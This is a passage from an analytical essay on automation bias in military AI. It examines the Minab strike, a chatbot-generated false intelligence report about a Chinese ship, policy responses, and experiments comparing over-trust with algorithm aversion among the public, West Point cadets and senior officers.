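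In September Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. In Erfan's summary, the officials cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, is misleading because the officials cited AI as only one of several causes.

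These accounts are compatible. Maven could have passed on an old database record as a recommendation, which people then accepted. Over-reliance made a difference only if people working without the software would have found the school. Reviewers with the same old record and images would probably have made the same mistake. But Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. If analysts would have spent some of those hours looking at recent images or searching the internet, relying on the software removed a safeguard. The public reports do not establish whether over-reliance made a difference.

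David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike was not fully autonomous, but the person could still have trusted Maven too much.

In April, before Bloomberg's report, Crootof blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. US forces had made similar mistakes in Afghanistan, and no one suggested that AI was to blame. They killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in a misdirected strike in 2021. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

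Starting in 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people and set up institutions to reduce civilian harm. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it eliminated those jobs and closed the institutions. The staffing cuts Bloomberg describes support Crootof's argument, but they do not prove that those employees would have caught this error.

Crootof is less convincing on the history of automation bias. She blames the bias for the Vincennes shootdown and claims that Aegis labelled the airliner as a fighter, but an operator, not Aegis, announced that it was an F-14.

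Central Command responded to the Minab strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Using more AI could remedy over-reliance on AI if the new checks draw on different information.

Adding an AI check to human review can either reduce errors or increase them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 records on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that human reviewers working alone catch half of them, leaving ten. An AI check that compares each record with recent satellite images might catch 16, leaving four even if the reviewers stop looking. But an AI check that uses the same outdated database will catch none, and if the reviewers stop checking because the software has approved the list, all 20 will remain.

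### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed another incident from the Iran war. That spring, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

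Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or drew a bad conclusion from ambiguous intercepts.

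If CNN's account is right, this is a clearer case of automation bias than Lavender or Minab. An analyst accepted a chatbot's wrong answer, and there is no sign that a commander had approved a known error rate or that an old database had caused the software's error. Organisational factors also contributed. CNN found that US military and intelligence bodies used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

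Unlike the analyst, the officers who received the report may not have known that AI had any part in it. Its format was familiar and normally meant that a person had weighed the evidence. Teaching the officers to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had told them a chatbot was the source.

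## Do policy and experiments treat over-trust as the bigger problem?

### Automation bias in official texts

Governments addressed automation bias in official texts before Lavender, Minab or the Chinese ship made the news. In February 2023 the Biden administration announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of norms that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that endorsing states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and cannot do, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025 negotiators at the UN talks on autonomous weapons included in their provisional text a broader instruction for states to take measures to detect, correct or mitigate the bias as far as possible.

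Both passages mention only over-trust, although an officer who understood a system's strengths would also be less likely to reject good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that over-trust gets more emphasis because AI's errors now tend to be plausible rather than obvious, and because people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, even when the results are equally bad. If an officer follows a machine's advice and strikes the wrong building, there are victims and perhaps an inquiry, but nobody may ever connect harm to an officer's decision to ignore a correct warning.

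They add that rejecting good advice can be just as harmful, but their example is the Vincennes, whose crew had no correct identification to reject.

Kahn and colleagues argued in a November 2024 study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. They traced automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and used the Patriot crews as an example of organisational causes. Their example for users was Tesla. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving its Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update, but it required no training, and the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues also compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits to examine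 technical design, and concluded that neither company's approach was inherently safer.

The study recommended qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces with clear notice of any change, and regular reviews of an organisation's rules for using a system. It consists mostly of accidents chosen to illustrate the problem. It explains how over-trust arises but does not indicate whether it is more common than under-trust.

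### Congress and independent checks

By 2026 some members of Congress wanted the law to require human checks on AI weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three House members introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. The bill would require human oversight or approval whenever the military intentionally uses an AI-enabled weapon to kill. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI.

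The second requirement is more useful, since a person can approve a target without learning anything new about it. But it might not have prevented the Minab strike, because the outdated record of the school was a non-AI source and would have matched Maven's recommendation.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, appears to have held the September hearing that Oliverio reported on, where witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough. According to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the witnesses included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the commission added Abraham's article on Lavender to the record. Its notice listed the loss of meaningful human control alongside misuse, accountability and gaps in the law. The hearing is good evidence that human rights advocates had taken up the worry about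 over-trust, but weaker evidence about the people who buy and use these systems.

### The Pentagon's push for adoption

Meanwhile, the Pentagon's leaders were pressing the military to adopt more AI and do so faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators that spring, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," while some Democrats complained that the military was ignoring guardrails.

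Steckler also cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. Unless the number of reviewers grew too, each target would get about a fiftieth of the attention it once did.

Leaders can push for AI adoption without thinking that soldiers trust it too little. Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. One is resistance from people inside the armed forces, but most, such as slow procurement, scarce data and weak industrial capacity, have little to do with trust.

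Steckler's main example of that resistance complicates the older worry about too little trust, because some units had a practical reason to reject the machine. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, which were meant to help the pilots see more. The Shadow was becoming obsolete, and some units deployed without it. One company commander said they had "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft available. Yet the Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report problems.

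By Steckler's account, the troops had judged the Shadow drone about right, and the institution above them relied on it too much. An official counting unused drones might have concluded instead that the troops trusted it too little. The Shadow was not an AI system, but the same could happen with AI if commanders treat low use as a fault in the users.

The older worry, that troops will trust AI too little, appears most plainly in a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) expects US forces to fight future wars with poor communications or none, and so to depend on systems that can keep working after losing contact with their operators. Daniels thinks the technology has advanced faster than the testing and training troops need to trust it, and wants military education to prepare them to use AI "with earned confidence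 rather than reflexive doubt".

"Earned confidence" is close to the "justified confidence" that the NSCAI asked for in 2021, and Daniels likewise wants it to rest on tests, including tests under battlefield conditions that were absent from the AI's training. "Reflexive doubt" is a more loaded phrase, because it implies that the doubt is unfounded. If the testing is as far behind as Daniels says, some of the doubt is reasonable. Several technology and defence companies, including Leidos and Primer AI, supported the report, though the Atlantic Council says it kept control of the content.

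Daniels also looks to Tesla for lessons on earning users' trust. Two years earlier, Kahn and colleagues had used Tesla to show what happens when users trust a system too much. A company can be very good at winning trust without keeping that trust in line with what its product can do.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

To learn which error people make more often, researchers have to know when the machine was right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used an aircraft identification game in which the correct answers were known. The players were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They played five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds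 to look at it.

In each round, participants gave an answer, usually saw advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still undergoing testing and training.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

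The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even those that corrected a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results does take account of whether the advice was right. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of answer changes that fixed a wrong answer rather than spoiled a right one rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with more. This suggests that knowing about AI can help people choose when to follow its advice, at least if they are unsure of themselves.

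### West Point cadets

Members of the public do not identify aircraft as part of their jobs, and military training might make people defer more to a machine or be more careful. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

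The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture. Changing to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and failing to change when the AI was right counted as algorithm aversion.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
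| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |

By these figures, cadets rejected correct advice more than eleven times as often as they followed incorrect advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. If that is right, policymakers who concentrate on over-trust are addressing the less common error.

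### How many cadets really rejected good advice?

The 229 rejections probably include many cases in which the cadet agreed with the AI. Cadets answered before they saw the advice, so those who were already right had no reason to change their answer when the AI gave the same one. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but 516 rounds is about the number expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice.

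Kahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at rounds with wrong advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, their model predicted that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates are roughly double the 3.9% and 9.0% in the table, as would be expected if about half of the rounds in the table had right advice.

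Cadets would then have received correct advice in about 258 rounds. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of those rounds, and only about 30 of the 229 "rejections" would be real. At 85%, about ten would be real. The true number of rejections could therefore be somewhat above or below the 20 cases of automation bias, and the published totals are not enough to determine which error was more common.

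Raw counts also tend to be higher for whichever error people had more chances to make. On the 77% assumption, cadets had about 59 chances to accept a correction and refused around half of them. They had about 199 chances to give up a right answer because of the AI, and did so only a tenth of the time. That would still be a strong tendency to stick with a first answer. At 85%, the refusal rate would drop to about a quarter.

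Sticking with a first answer does not necessarily show distrust of machines. Across the whole experiment, cadets changed their answers about as rarely for human analysts (6.1%) as for AI (6.5%). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

### Why the test may understate over-trust

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is more secure, since it remained after the adjustments, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may help, but in their model a participant's background in AI did not significantly predict automation bias. They also did not compare cadets before and after training. They surveyed the public in nine countries in 2022, and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. They argue that this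 gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they had described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is reasonable to trust a well-tested system more, but in this experiment the description did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers separately randomized whether the advice was right. A contractor could mislead an officer who relied on such descriptions by exaggerating how well it had tested a product.

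Several features of the test probably made over-trust look rarer than it would be in a command post:

- **Order:** Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing a list of targets from Maven sees the machine's suggestion first and may never form an independent view.
- **Omissions:** The test could not detect errors of omission, which were common among Skitka's students.
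- **Habit:** Ten rounds gave participants little time to get used to a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with automation that is constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

The task was also easy to check by eye, because a cadet could compare a wing with the guide on the screen. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, notes that people can in principle verify the answers of software that identifies vehicles, while language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning pose a different challenge. The officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship had to go back to the underlying intelligence to check it.

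### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets are also much younger than the people who will decide how to use these systems. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read descriptions of imaginary military AI systems and rated their trust in each (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the system's precision, its purpose, how much control people kept, and how many civilians it killed.

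On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the greatest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 for the systems that killed the most civilians. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to a definition of under-trust, though the officer accepted that AI was a big part of the future.

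Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but their answers are better evidence that trust depends on conditions. On average, they leaned towards trust (above 0.5, the scale's neutral point) for most of the features he varied, including full autonomy. They also trusted systems more under either US or international regulation than under none, so rules written to prevent over-trust could make officers more willing to use AI.

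The survey measured attitudes, and someone who says a machine must be precise may still fail to notice when it is wrong. The officers also knew things about each system that they would not know in a war. Lushenko (2024) also cautions in *Trust but verify* that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

In November 2023 Lushenko asked similar questions of nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes across the United States. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept AI that misidentified targets more often, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. This may alarm people who worry about over-trust, although the cadets knew how precise each system was and were prepared to tolerate its mistakes.
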